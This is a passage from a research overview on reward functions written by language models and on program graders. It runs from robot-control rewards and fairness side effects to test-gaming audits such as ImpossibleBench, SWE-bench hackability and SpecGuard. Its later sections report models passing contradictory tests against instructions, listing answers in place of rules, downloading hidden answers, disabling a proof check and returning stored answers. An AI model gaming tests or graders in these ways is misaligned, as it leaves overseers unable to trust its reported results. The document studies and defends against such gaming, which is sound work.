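|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | just above 0.42 | 0.47 |
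| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

On the arm tasks, generated rewards did better than human-written ones on both measures, so there is no sign that the extra success came from ignoring the instruction. The humanoid tasks are harder to judge because the human-written rewards rarely led to success. An agent that learns nothing cannot game its reward, so a lower gaming rate for those rewards would be only weak evidence in their favour.

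These are averages, so subtracting one column from another does not give a gaming rate. The scale of the ratings is also uncertain. According to the paper's appendix, Lee and colleagues divided the ratings by 5, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible score, yet they report 0.08 for one human-written reward. Part of RDA's lead over Eureka on this measure is expected, because RDA selects rewards using a model's assessment of the videos, and a similar model produces the scores.

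### Rewards that favour one group over another

When a policy shares out something scarce, a faulty reward can serve some people at the expense of others. In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) studied this with data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends mothers health information as recorded phone messages. Health workers can call a limited number of women each week to encourage them to keep listening. The researchers simulated a planner that chose 210 of 2,100 women to call each week for 12 weeks, with priorities set by reward code that Gemini Pro wrote.

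Suppose the request is to prioritise women with low incomes and older women. Two short reward functions both look like reasonable translations:

```
reward_sum     = listening * low_income + listening * older
reward_product = listening * low_income * older
```

Every variable is 1 if true and 0 if false. The table gives the reward for each week in which a woman listens.

| Woman | No priorities | Sum | Product |
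|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, older | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Low income, younger | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Higher income, older | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Higher income, younger | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the product, the planner gains nothing by calling a younger woman with a low income, although the request specified her group. The planner is maximising its reward correctly, and the total reward would not reveal the problem, so someone has to look at each group separately.

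Verma and colleagues found that when the language model chose among its own candidate rewards, it sometimes picked one that left one of the two named groups worse off than it would have been with no priorities at all. They don't report how often this happened, but they do give averages over 18 requests, each tried on 15 simulated populations. The shift in the last column measures how far benefits moved between groups that the request did not mention, so lower is better.

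| Who selects the reward | Asked to avoid side effects? | Gain for the named groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | No | 6.8% | 0.30 |
| Language model | Yes | −0.3% | 0.28 |
| Fixed formula | No | 13.1% | 0.32 |
| Fixed formula | Yes | 15.4% | 0.10 |

Asking the language model to avoid side effects hardly reduced them and eliminated the gain. The alternative was to simulate each candidate, score it separately on every goal and combine the scores with a formula that the user picks, such as their sum or the lowest score. This worked much better, probably because the formula always included the simulated results for every goal.

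A shift is not always a fault, since with calls for only a tenth of the women, prioritizing some means fewer calls for others. The effects of the calls were also largely synthetic, because ARMMAN had too few recorded calls to estimate them well.

### The counts side by side

The next table lists these results alongside counts from earlier sections. Wang, Tang and colleagues labelled the faults in Haiku's rewards, and Ma, Subramanian and colleagues judged racing agents. The last three rows come from Knox and colleagues' study of driving rewards and from the experiment and survey by Booth and colleagues.

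| Rewards | What counts as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, two-handed tasks | High reward while failing the task | 10.4%, total not stated |
| URDP, two-handed tasks | High reward while failing the task | 4.7%, total not stated |
| Haiku, grid worlds and simulated robots | A repeated bonus is the main fault in the code | 23 of 49 revised rewards |
| GPT-4o, racing, comments from a model | The final agent collides or leaves the track too often | 7 of 10 searches |
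| Gemini Pro, health calls | Benefits shift between groups that the request did not mention | No count; average shift 0.30 over 270 cases |
| Written by people, driving | Crashing halfway earns more than staying parked | 7 of 9 published rewards |
| Written by people, grid world | The best policy under the reward does worse at the real task | 16 of 30 participants |
| Written by people, recent projects | The designer caught the agent exploiting a loophole | 7 of 24 practitioners |

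These rows shouldn't be ranked because they measure different things. Some describe trained agents and others only the reward function, whose loopholes an agent may never find. The survey counts designers, each of whom may have tried many versions. The human figures are not low, but they don't show that people write worse rewards than language models.

A fair comparison would use one rule to judge whether generated and human-written rewards were gamed on the same tasks. The 20 two-handed tasks would suit this well, since each already has a human-written reward. Yang, Tong and colleagues would have had to check only 20 more rewards, although 20 would be too few to detect a modest difference.

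### Gaming that looks like success

Rates based on a task metric leave out gaming of the metric itself, because those runs count as successes. For example, the humanoid in the package delivery task was instructed to walk to the package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to the goal. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw it there. Eureka's success rate averaged 50% over this task and a second one that it never solved, so it must have succeeded at this one nearly every time. The rule in the scissors study would therefore count this reward as sound, even though the humanoid scored only 0.28 for following the instruction.

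RDA's first attempts had a similar fault. The humanoid leaned its torso on the package and pushed, with full success but a score of 0.30. GPT-5 detected from the videos that the hands were barely touching the package. It changed the code to multiply the reward for moving the package forward by the weaker of the two hands' contact scores, so that this reward is zero if either hand is off. After further revisions, the score rose to 0.68. Lee and colleagues wrote the instruction themselves, and the benchmark's success test accepts a thrown package, so the fault lies in using that test to measure whether the instruction was followed.

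The 20 two-handed tasks include the block and bucket task and the kettle task. Eureka's metrics for these count a block beside the bucket and a kettle that pours nothing as successes. If Yang, Tong and colleagues used the same metrics, their 10.4% leaves out any agent that exploited these flaws. Their causal graph would also favour reward components that help an agent exploit them, since it learns which components raise the success score.

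To measure this kind of gaming, people would have to watch the selected policies and compare them with the instruction, without knowing which reward produced which policy. They would need many tasks, because if they watched one policy for each of 20 tasks and found no gaming, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

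## Whether readable code helps people find faults

Researchers who generate rewards as code often give readability as a reason for doing so. Xie and colleagues write that neural reward models are not interpretable, and Ma and colleagues contrast their "white-box" code with the black boxes that other methods produce. Neither team tested whether readability helps anyone find a fault. The argument that it does rests on four claims:

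1. The code contains everything that determines the reward.
2. A reviewer can understand it.
3. From the code, the reviewer can foresee what a learning algorithm will do.
4. The reviewer can correct a faulty line without disturbing the rest.

### What the code leaves out

As in the grid world example, the best policy also depends on settings outside the reward code, such as the discount factor. Xie and colleagues used discount factors of 0.85, 0.95 and 0.99, depending on the benchmark and the learning algorithm. A bonus ten steps away keeps about 20% of its value at 0.85 and about 90% at 0.99.

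Reward code also calls functions that are defined in other files. For example, GPT-4's cabinet-door reward adds a bonus when the door is still, and it uses `check_static()` to test for that. The expert's reward for the same task treats the door as still if its speed is at most 0.1 and its rotation speed is at most 1, presumably in metres and radians per second. If `check_static()` uses the same limits, the robot can keep the bonus by opening the door slowly. A reader would have to look up the definition of `check_static()` to find out, because the reward function doesn't show the limits.

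This gap is fairly easy to close, because an engineer can give the reviewer the helper functions and training settings along with the reward.

### Using the code to explain results

The best evidence that people can learn from generated code is an analysis by Xie and colleagues. After training, they read the reward functions to work out why some did better than others. GPT-4 had written some with an expert's reward function for another task in the prompt, and others without one.

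| Task | Result | Explanation | Does the printed code fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a faucet | The reward without an example beat the one with it | It lets the robot turn the faucet with one side of the gripper | Yes |
| Open a cabinet door | The reward without an example beat the one with it | The one with an example has no component for the door's position | No |
| Open a cabinet door | The reward with an example beat the expert's | It leaves out the final stage, in which the door must come to rest | Yes |
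| Pick up a cube | The reward with an example beat the expert's | It has a similar structure but different weights | Yes |

The method works best in the faucet explanation. In one reward, the component for turning the handle always counts, while in the other it counts only when the robot is gripping the handle. A reader can find this difference in a few minutes.

Xie and colleagues' claim that the door component is missing does not match the code they print. Until the door reaches its target, that code adds twice the difference between the door's position and the target. The reward written without an example has the same component at a weight of only 0.4. Perhaps they were describing a different draft.

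The printed code also suggests another explanation, though neither explanation has been tested. A robot could lose a good deal of reward if its fingers slipped slightly while it pulled, because the code rewards closeness to the handle on a logarithmic scale. Moving the fingers from 1 centimetre away to 1 millimetre adds about 2.3 per step, nearly half of the 5 that the code adds for an open door.

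GPT-4 probably copied the weights in the cube result from the expert code in its prompt, although Xie and colleagues take the result as a sign that language models can tune weights.

All these explanations came after the results, and it is easier to explain a known result than to predict one. To test an explanation, someone has to change the relevant line of code and train again, as Xie and colleagues did when they removed the stages from expert rewards. Still, anyone can compare their claims with the published code and find the one that doesn't fit. If the reward were a neural network, checking the claims would require the network itself and a set of experiments.

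### A reward that looks wrong and works

Ma and colleagues print a reward that a careful reviewer would probably reject. It trains a robot hand to turn an object to a target orientation, and it scored 1.45 on their normalised scale, where the human-written reward scores 1. With shorter names and new comments, it comes to this:

```
d = dot(object_rot, goal_rot)
q = min(d, 1 - d)                     # meant to lie between 0 and 1
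rotation = exp(-0.5 * q)
near = finger_dist < 0.1              # 1 or 0 for each fingertip
closeness = mean(exp(-10 * finger_dist * near))
penalty = 0.5 * (1 - product(near))   # 0 only if every fingertip is near
total = rotation * closeness - penalty
```

The rotation component has the same sign problem as the robot-hand reward discussed earlier, because `d` can be 1 or −1 when the object is perfectly aligned. As a result, `q` ranges from −1 to 0.5, although a comment in the original gives the range as 0 to 1.

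| Object is off by | Rotation component, `d` positive | Rotation component, `d` negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| 120 degrees | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| 180 degrees | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The component works as intended when `d` is negative, but when `d` is positive, an aligned object receives no more reward than one that is half a turn off.

The closeness component is wrong too. For a fingertip more than 10 centimetres from the object's centre, `near` is 0, so the exponential equals 1, its highest value. A fingertip 5 centimetres away gets only 0.61. The penalty reduces this advantage but does not always remove it. If the object is aligned and `d` is −1, the reward is 1.00 with all the fingertips 5 centimetres away and 1.15 with all of them withdrawn. Withdrawing the hand would presumably drop the object, which may be why the hand did not learn to do this in training.

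Ma and colleagues present this reward as a design principle that may run counter to human intuition. The arithmetic suggests instead that the reward contains two mistakes and that training succeeded despite them. Either way, a reviewer who rejected it would have rejected a reward that outperformed the human one on the task metric.

### What the correlations mean

For each of the nine Isaac Gym tasks, Ma and colleagues calculated the values that a Eureka reward and the human-written reward gave to every step recorded while a policy trained on the Eureka reward, then measured the correlation between the two. Most Eureka rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones and still outperformed them. The correlation was lower on harder tasks and negative for a few rewards, including the example above (−0.26).

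A reviewer who judges a generated reward by how closely it resembles their own design would therefore reject many good ones. But a reward with a low correlation can still be easy to judge. Another reward, for opening a cabinet, has a correlation of −0.30. Two of its components reward the gripper for approaching and grasping the handle, and neither can exceed 1. The third is e^(20x), where x is how far the cabinet is open. It rises from 1 when the cabinet is closed to about 2,400 when the task counts as done, so a reader can see that the code rewards opening the cabinet above all.

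Two rewards can be negatively correlated and still favour the same behaviour. Suppose an agent reaches a goal in three moves, and the human reward for those moves is 0, 0 and 1. Ignoring discounting, potential-based shaping with potentials of 0, 1, 2 and finally 0 changes these values to 1, 1 and −1. The correlation between the two sequences is −1, the lowest possible, but both rewards have the same best policy.

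Ma and colleagues suggest, based on Eureka's success at improving human-written rewards, that people generally know which variables matter for a task but are less good at combining them into a reward. If they are right, a human reviewer should be better at noticing a missing variable than at judging a weight or a formula.

### Short rewards and unforeseen behaviour

People have failed to foresee the effects of much simpler rewards. In the block-stacking case that Krakovna and colleagues describe, the reward was a single height. Skalse and colleagues mention two others. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, learned to turn cartwheels so fast that it broke the simulator. An evolutionary algorithm meant to design an oscillating circuit produced a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead.

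A reviewer would have had to think of the computers in the room to foresee the radio, and reading the objective more carefully would not have revealed it. The cartwheel depended on how strong the learning algorithm was, since weaker ones had run on the same robot without finding it.

Collections of faulty reward functions cannot show how often people find faults by reading the code, because a fault that somebody noticed and corrected before training would rarely appear in them.

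Knowing that a reward is flawed is not enough to predict whether training will lead to reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately built imperfect rewards for nine settings, and training led to reward hacking in five of them.

Engineers seem to know from experience that reading a reward function doesn't reveal all its faults. Eight of the teams that Knox and colleagues contacted described how they designed their driving rewards. All eight started with a weighted sum, which is about the most readable form a reward can take, and then adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

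Some faults are much easier to see than others. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled generated rewards for Wang, Tang and colleagues, it found every misread interface but missed about a third of the repeated bonuses. A reader can find a wrong action number by comparing the code with the documentation, but to find a repeated bonus, they have to imagine a behaviour and add up its reward over an episode. People may not show the same pattern as Sonnet, but many participants in Booth and colleagues' experiment had trouble with the same kind of sum.

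### Practitioners choosing between two rewards

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) measured how well people can judge reward functions by reading them. They asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the grid world with food and water. Most of the functions came from participants in Booth and colleagues' experiment or were rescaled versions of those functions.

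The practitioners first passed a short quiz on the rules and played the game. They then saw videos of 12 rollouts, ranked from best to worst by a supposed expert, and had to pick which of two reward functions better matched the expert's preferences. Sometimes they also saw a score for each function, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, with or without a chart that compared the rankings.

The coefficient measures how well a reward's ranking of rollouts agrees with a person's:

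(P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The result ranges from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, it equals the score that the Gran Turismo system used to filter rewards.

Suppose a driving reward gives 10 for a successful journey, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car. Most people would prefer the parked car. A successful journey, staying parked, a crash and the risky car form six pairs, and people would agree with the reward on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67.

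| What practitioners saw | Chose the better reward | Reported workload |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Reward functions and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Reward functions, coefficient and chart | 95% | 1.83 |

With only the reward functions, 55% of the 11 practitioners did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Three got every choice right without help, so some people can choose correctly just by reading the functions. One participant called it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Another said all the necessary information was there but would take a long time to go through on paper.

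That second comment probably describes the main obstacle. The reward functions were only a few numbers long, and the practitioners had the rules, the videos and the expert's ranking, but not the return of each rollout, which a computer can calculate instantly. This suggests that people have more trouble predicting the effects of a reward than understanding its code.

The size of the improvement is less certain. The "expert" ranking came from the task metric, which also determined the right answers, so the coefficient was close to an answer key. A real expert's rankings would contain mistakes and take time to collect. Muslimani and colleagues also looked for pairs that were likely to mislead, such as rewards that differed in scale or favoured immediate gains, so 65% may be too low for typical pairs. But a reward for a robot hand is far longer than these, so 65% may be too high for code of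 that length.

### What a reader can certify

A more ambitious use of reading would be to certify that an agent cannot game a reward at all. The theory by Skalse and colleagues makes this look nearly impossible. Written out, their definition calls two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards.

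Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose its reward code is one line:

```
return attic + bedroom + kitchen   # each is 1 if clean, otherwise 0
```

If the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2, this proxy is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the owner values the kitchen at 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more under the proxy than cleaning the kitchen alone (2 compared with 1) but is worth less to the owner (2.5 compared with 3). The code is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell whether the proxy is hackable without also knowing how much the owner values each room.

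Similarly, leaving out a room is sometimes harmless. If all three rooms matter equally, a reward for the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but a reward for the attic alone is hackable, because the two missing rooms together matter more than the one included.

The result is stricter once policies can involve chance. Suppose the true reward and the proxy agree on the best and worst policies, but a third policy lies 40% of the way from worst to best under the true reward and 60% of the way under the proxy. A policy that tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between following the best policy and the worst lies at 50% under both rewards. Switching from the coin-toss policy to the third policy therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

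To rule this out, both rewards must rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same holds for ordinary policies that choose at random at each step. The only exception is a reward that scores all policies equally, which provides no basis for learning. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered. For any finite set of policies that behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward, but finding it requires knowing the true reward.

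A reviewer can certify one part of a reward, the potential-based shaping, from its form. Muslimani and colleagues prove that such shaping preserves the ranking of all behaviours that share the same starting conditions, not just the choice of the best policy. Their proof assumes that episodes never end. Under that assumption, a reviewer can approve the shaping without knowing the task, but needs to know the task to judge whether the rest of the reward describes it.

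Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts policies that an agent would hardly ever find, such as a policy that solves climate change when the agent is learning to wash dishes. Hackable rewards are also often harmless. The cleaning robot gets the most reward by cleaning all three rooms, which is what its owner wants in either case. The conflict matters only if something, such as a small battery, keeps the robot from cleaning them all.

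*Correlated Proxies*, from 2024, therefore proposes a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates formally. It starts from a reference policy and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward in the situations which that policy encounters. Such a proxy is hackable if

J(best policy under the proxy) < J(reference policy)

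where J is the expected return under the true reward. If the reference robot cleans one room and the trained robot cleans two, the proxy passes, even if three would have been better.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical standard, but it concerns how well two policies do at the real task, and finding that out normally requires running them. Skalse and colleagues similarly recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

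### Changing one line

Being able to edit a reward is probably the strongest advantage of code, but a small edit can have wider effects. In the robot-hand reward above, a reviewer could correct the rotation component by setting `q` to 1 − |d|, which treats both signs alike. An aligned object would then always get a rotation component of 1.00. Because the code multiplies rotation by closeness, the correction also changes how the hand should hold its fingers:

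| Aligned object, `d` = −1 | Original code | Corrected rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Fingertips 5 centimetres away | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Fingertips withdrawn | 1.15 | 0.50 |

In this case the side effect is welcome, because keeping the fingers near the object now earns more reward than withdrawing them, but it could as easily have been harmful. Ma and colleagues did not test a corrected version, so nobody knows whether it would train a better policy. Components that the code only adds together are easier to change separately, although changing one still alters the relative influence of the others.

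A language model asked for a correction may also rewrite the whole function. In one small but clear example, readable code helped a person notice that GPT-4 had dropped the humanoid's penalty for a low torso.

In the feedback experiments with Text2Reward, people saw only videos and learning curves, while GPT-4 read the code. The experiments suggest that readable rewards help a language model make repairs, but they do not provide similar evidence that readable rewards help human reviewers.

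### The comparison with learned reward models

A learned reward model has no line of code to correct. Researchers can change one input at a time and see how the score changes, but this shows only how the model behaves on the inputs they try.

But the coefficient, the aid that most helped the practitioners in Muslimani and colleagues' study, does not need readable code. It uses only the total reward of each rollout, which a neural network can compute as well as a program can. So a team with a learned reward model could detect a wrong ranking just as easily. Readable code would help at the next step, when the team wants to know which component caused the wrong ranking and how to fix it.

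### A trial that would settle it

None of these studies compares reviewers who can see the reward code with reviewers who can't. The practitioners in Muslimani and colleagues' study always saw the reward functions, and the people commenting on Text2Reward's robots never did.

A direct test would use generated rewards whose effects are already known from training, some of them gamed and some sound. Without the sound ones, a reviewer could score perfectly by objecting to everything. All reviewers would get the task description and a tool that calculates the return of any rollout they choose. Half of them, chosen at random, would also see the code. Hiding the code makes a fairer comparison than substituting a neural network, which might have different faults.

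Each reviewer would first predict whether and how an agent will game the reward, then watch a video of the trained agent and propose a repair. Reviewers without the code could describe the repair in words for a language model to carry out, as in Text2Reward. The researchers would train a new agent on each repaired reward and record how many faults each group found, how many false alarms it raised and how often its repairs worked.

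Researchers testing whether readable code helps people find faults would need to judge people's repairs by the agent's behaviour. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) is a model for this. In its experiment, 14 robotics experts designed driving rewards, and the researchers assessed the results with seven tests for faults such as collisions, leaving the track and stopping. They kept these tests out of the reward so that the car could not simply learn to pass them.

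Such a trial would have to be much larger than the existing studies. If reviewers without the code predict correctly half the time, detecting an improvement to 65% with 80% power takes about 170 independent judgements in each group. Several judgements by one person, or of one reward, are not independent, so the trial would need more than that. The rewards should also vary in length, because reading the code may help a lot with a five-line function but hardly at all with a hundred-line one.

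## Program graders for training language models

Developers also use reward code to train language models themselves. The model writes an answer, a program checks it, and the result of the check is the reward. The usual name for this is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several kinds of checker, including algebra software for mathematics, database lookups for factual questions, and unit tests for code. A unit test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Training maximises

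E[verify(y, y\*)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is the model's answer, y\* is the known correct answer, and verify is the grader. The second term, weighted by β, penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference version of itself.

According to the guide, the only failure left with this method is an answer that passes the check without being correct, because there is no flawed reward model to game. That failure is itself specification gaming, and recent audits have found that widely used graders allow it.

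### A trainee that can read its own tests

A robot policy finds loopholes in its reward function by trial and error, but a language model may be able to read the tests and work out what will pass before trying anything. It can answer with any program, including one that treats the tested inputs as special cases. If the model works on the same computer that runs the tests, it may also be able to change the grader.

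Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how readily models game tests in *ImpossibleBench*. They took coding tasks with existing tests and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests to contradict the task description. For example, if the description implies that f(2) is 4, the altered test might require 5. A correct program then fails, so any program that passes has gamed the tests.

The instructions told the models to leave the tests alone and to stop if they found a flawed one. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the tasks from real software projects in which Claude had changed one expected value. On short programming puzzles with the same kind of change, it passed 2.9%. On puzzles with two contradictory tests, it passed 92% with looser instructions and 1% with the strictest ones. These models had already finished training, so the figures show what they tended to do but not how they learned it.

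### Passing the check without finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned to game its grader during training. Each task lists some trains and their cars, and says which trains go east. The model has to find the rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The grader, which people designed, applies the rule to the listed trains. In outline, it works like this:

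```
def reward(rule, trains):
    correct = all(rule(train) == train.goes_east for train in trains)
    return 1 if correct else 0
```

A model can pass this check by naming the eastbound trains one by one instead of giving a rule. Every line of the code works as intended, but the code lacks a requirement, as did the reward for the robot arm that flipped the block.

Helff and colleagues detect answers that list names instead of stating a real rule. They rename every train and car, leave colours and other properties unchanged, and check the same answer again. Only a real rule still works. They gave each model 1,000 tasks.

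| Model | Shortcuts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B, trained for longer | 13 |
| Eight models without this kind of training | 0 |

Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with verifiable rewards. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because GPT-5 nano alone produced about three quarters of the shortcuts, some models trained this way produced none, and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models.

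Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one with the original check and one with the check on renamed trains. About halfway through the first run, the reward kept rising while the score on renamed trains levelled off. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. In the second run, no gap appeared. There was only one run of each kind, but the two differed only in the grader. The repair is also tiny:

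```
def reward(rule, trains):
    renamed = rename(trains)
    correct = all(rule(train) == train.goes_east for train in renamed)
    return 1 if correct else 0
```

### How often tests accept wrong code

Unit tests can also pass wrong code if they cover too little. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for this problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. Each task comes with tests written by the project's developers and the fix they adopted.

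For 49 of the tasks, Rajan gave a language model the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the real fix, and had it propose up to three patches that would pass without solving the problem. A patch that passes may still be correct, so Rajan ran each passing patch and the real fix on 6 to 12 further inputs. The table gives the share of tasks for which a passing patch behaved differently from the real fix.

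| Attacker | Differs on any input | Differs on an input that the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the real fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is probably the better guide, since two valid fixes can differ on inputs that the report never mentions. The rates depend on the attacker as well as the tests, so a set that looks safe may not be safe with a stronger trainee. They also come from only two projects, and SWE-bench Verified is mainly for testing models. In R2E-Gym, which is for training them, Rajan found that between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks were gameable.

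When Claude Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the real fix, 28 of its 91 passing patches were the real fix anyway. The audit had to compare patches with the fix to avoid counting those 28 as exploits.

A task that can be gamed harms training only if the model being trained games it, so Rajan also examined code that models had already learned from. SWE-smith is a training set made by planting bugs in open-source projects and keeping the repairs that pass the projects' own tests. Rajan checked 873 passing repairs that did not match the real fix word for word. Of these, 169 (19.4%) gave a different answer from the real fix on an input that the task described, and a model reviewing the differences judged 60 (6.9%) to be wrong. In two other training sets, the figures were 5.4% and 2.3%. No person checked these judgements, and a second model judged more of the SWE-smith repairs to be wrong.

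### Tests written by models

A language model can quickly write more tests to supplement weak ones, but faulty tests would penalize correct answers if used as rewards. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 for tests that would reject the wrong patches. Of the 105 that ran to a clear result, 65 (61.9%) also rejected the real fix. Some tried to import code from the wrong place, and others required the opposite of what the documentation said.

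Asking another model to check the tests did not help much. The model judged that many of them blocked the incorrect patch, but of the 61 such verdicts that could be settled by running the tests, 30 were wrong. In one version of the experiment, it judged that 7 of 8 tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

A better method is to run each new test on the real fix and the wrong patch, and keep the test only if the real fix passes and the wrong patch fails. With this rule, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data. Model-written graders can therefore be useful when a correct answer is available to check them against, but these results give little reason to trust them without one.

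### Proving that a task is faulty

Some tests reject every correct program. If honest attempts at a task always earn a reward of 0, training can reinforce only attempts that game the tests. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit in which the tests for at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks rejected correct solutions.

Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, try to find tasks that contradict themselves before any trainee sees them. One model reads the description and the codebase, but not the tests, and writes a precise specification in Lean, a language with a built-in proof checker. A second model translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two. Lean then checks the statement

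¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)

which means that no program f can satisfy both the specification and the tests. If the proof succeeds, anyone can check it again without trusting the models that wrote it.

Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on 349 SWE-bench tasks whose human-written tests they had altered in the style of ImpossibleBench. They compared the results with a majority vote of five verdicts from a model judge. Both methods used GPT-5.6 Sol.

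| Outcome | SpecGuard | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Clears the faulty task | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Reaches no conclusion | 34.9% | 0% |
| Raises a false alarm on an unaltered task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The judge found slightly more conflicts and raised fewer false alarms, but SpecGuard seldom clears a faulty task, and it supplied a proof for 51.1% of the altered tasks. A developer with tasks to spare could also discard the inconclusive ones, which would remove about 92% of the faulty tasks and about 24% of the sound ones.

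The proof covers only the translations. Biyani and Dvijotham read 60 of them and found that 52 were faithful to the original task. They also tried SpecGuard on 22 conflicts that had arisen naturally in public projects. It found nine, cleared one and reached no conclusion on twelve. SpecGuard also doesn't look for tests that accept too much, so it wouldn't replace an audit like Rajan's.

### Checks that work because the grader is code

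Engineers can run a program grader on any answers they choose. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing the grader before training, which means feeding it large numbers of generated answers and looking for wrong ones that pass. It also suggests examining the answers that a lenient version and a strict version of the grader grade differently.

Rajan ran a similar test on the graders for 40 scientific tasks, without using a language model. He damaged correct outputs by adding noise, shuffling rows or deleting values, and sent 780 damaged versions to the graders. Five of the 40 graders accepted output that was clearly wrong. One of them checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table.

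Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* gives advice for users of AlphaEvolve, a system that has language models rewrite a program again and again and keeps the versions with the best scores. This is a search, like Eureka's, and doesn't train the models, but the programs it produces can game the user's scoring code in the same way. Several of the recommended checks are simple to automate:

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
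|---|---|---|
| Scan the submitted code for forbidden functions | Attempts to reach outside the task | Wrong answers that use only permitted functions |
| Compare the code outside the editable part with the original | Changes to the surrounding program | Gaming inside the editable part |
| Run the program twice on the same input | Results that depend on chance | Wrong results that never vary |
| Flag programs that finish implausibly fast | Stored answers | Gaming that takes a normal amount of time |
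| Test the winner on data kept out of the search | Programs that fit only the original data | Faults that the new data share |

Google Cloud also recommends fixed random seeds, which make the test data the same in every run. Scores are then comparable, but the data is predictable. One rewarded repair in the SWE-smith data checked for the tests' random numbers and returned stored answers. The final test on held-out data should therefore use different seeds.

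### Who should see the grader

The last item in Google Cloud's list is to put the scoring logic in a file the language model cannot see. Zhong and colleagues tested this with their impossible tasks. Hiding the tests reduced successful gaming to almost nothing, but the models also did worse on the original, sound tasks. Giving the models read-only access to the tests restored their performance on the original tasks. It also stopped them from editing the tests, but not from writing code that handled the tested inputs as special cases.

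The result for hidden tests follows partly from the design, because a model that can't see a test is unlikely to guess the wrong value it requires. These tasks therefore provide little evidence about subtler gaming. A model can also learn to exploit a loophole without seeing the grader's code, as the OLMo model did when it learned from the rewards alone to list trains.

Hiding the tests also makes the task description more important. In 51 of Biyani and Dvijotham's 349 altered tasks, the disputed test concerned behaviour that the description did not specify. Someone who can read such a test can at least see what it requires.

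But reviewers need to see everything. Rajan's audit required the tests and the real fixes. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), a system for protecting the graders of language model agents, traces how an agent's work could influence its score. It needed only the task files to find between 77% and 100% of the exploit routes that people had identified in three public benchmarks.

Publishing the grader helps reviewers but may also expose it to the model being trained. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that found the public source of its task, downloaded the hidden answers, and received full reward for submitting a result based on them.

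Running the grader on a separate computer would not have prevented this, nor does it solve every other problem. In one theorem-proving task, the grader was isolated, but the agent's submission included a setting that turned off part of the proof check. The developer has to control both what enters the grader and who can edit it. *Truthgate* (2026) describes a set-up that keeps the hidden checks and a signed log of the agent's actions out of the agent's reach.

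A reasonable compromise is to publish the grading method, show the test data only to reviewers, and replace the data from time to time. Outsiders can still inspect the code, but they cannot repeat the whole audit.

### Spotting gaming in transcripts

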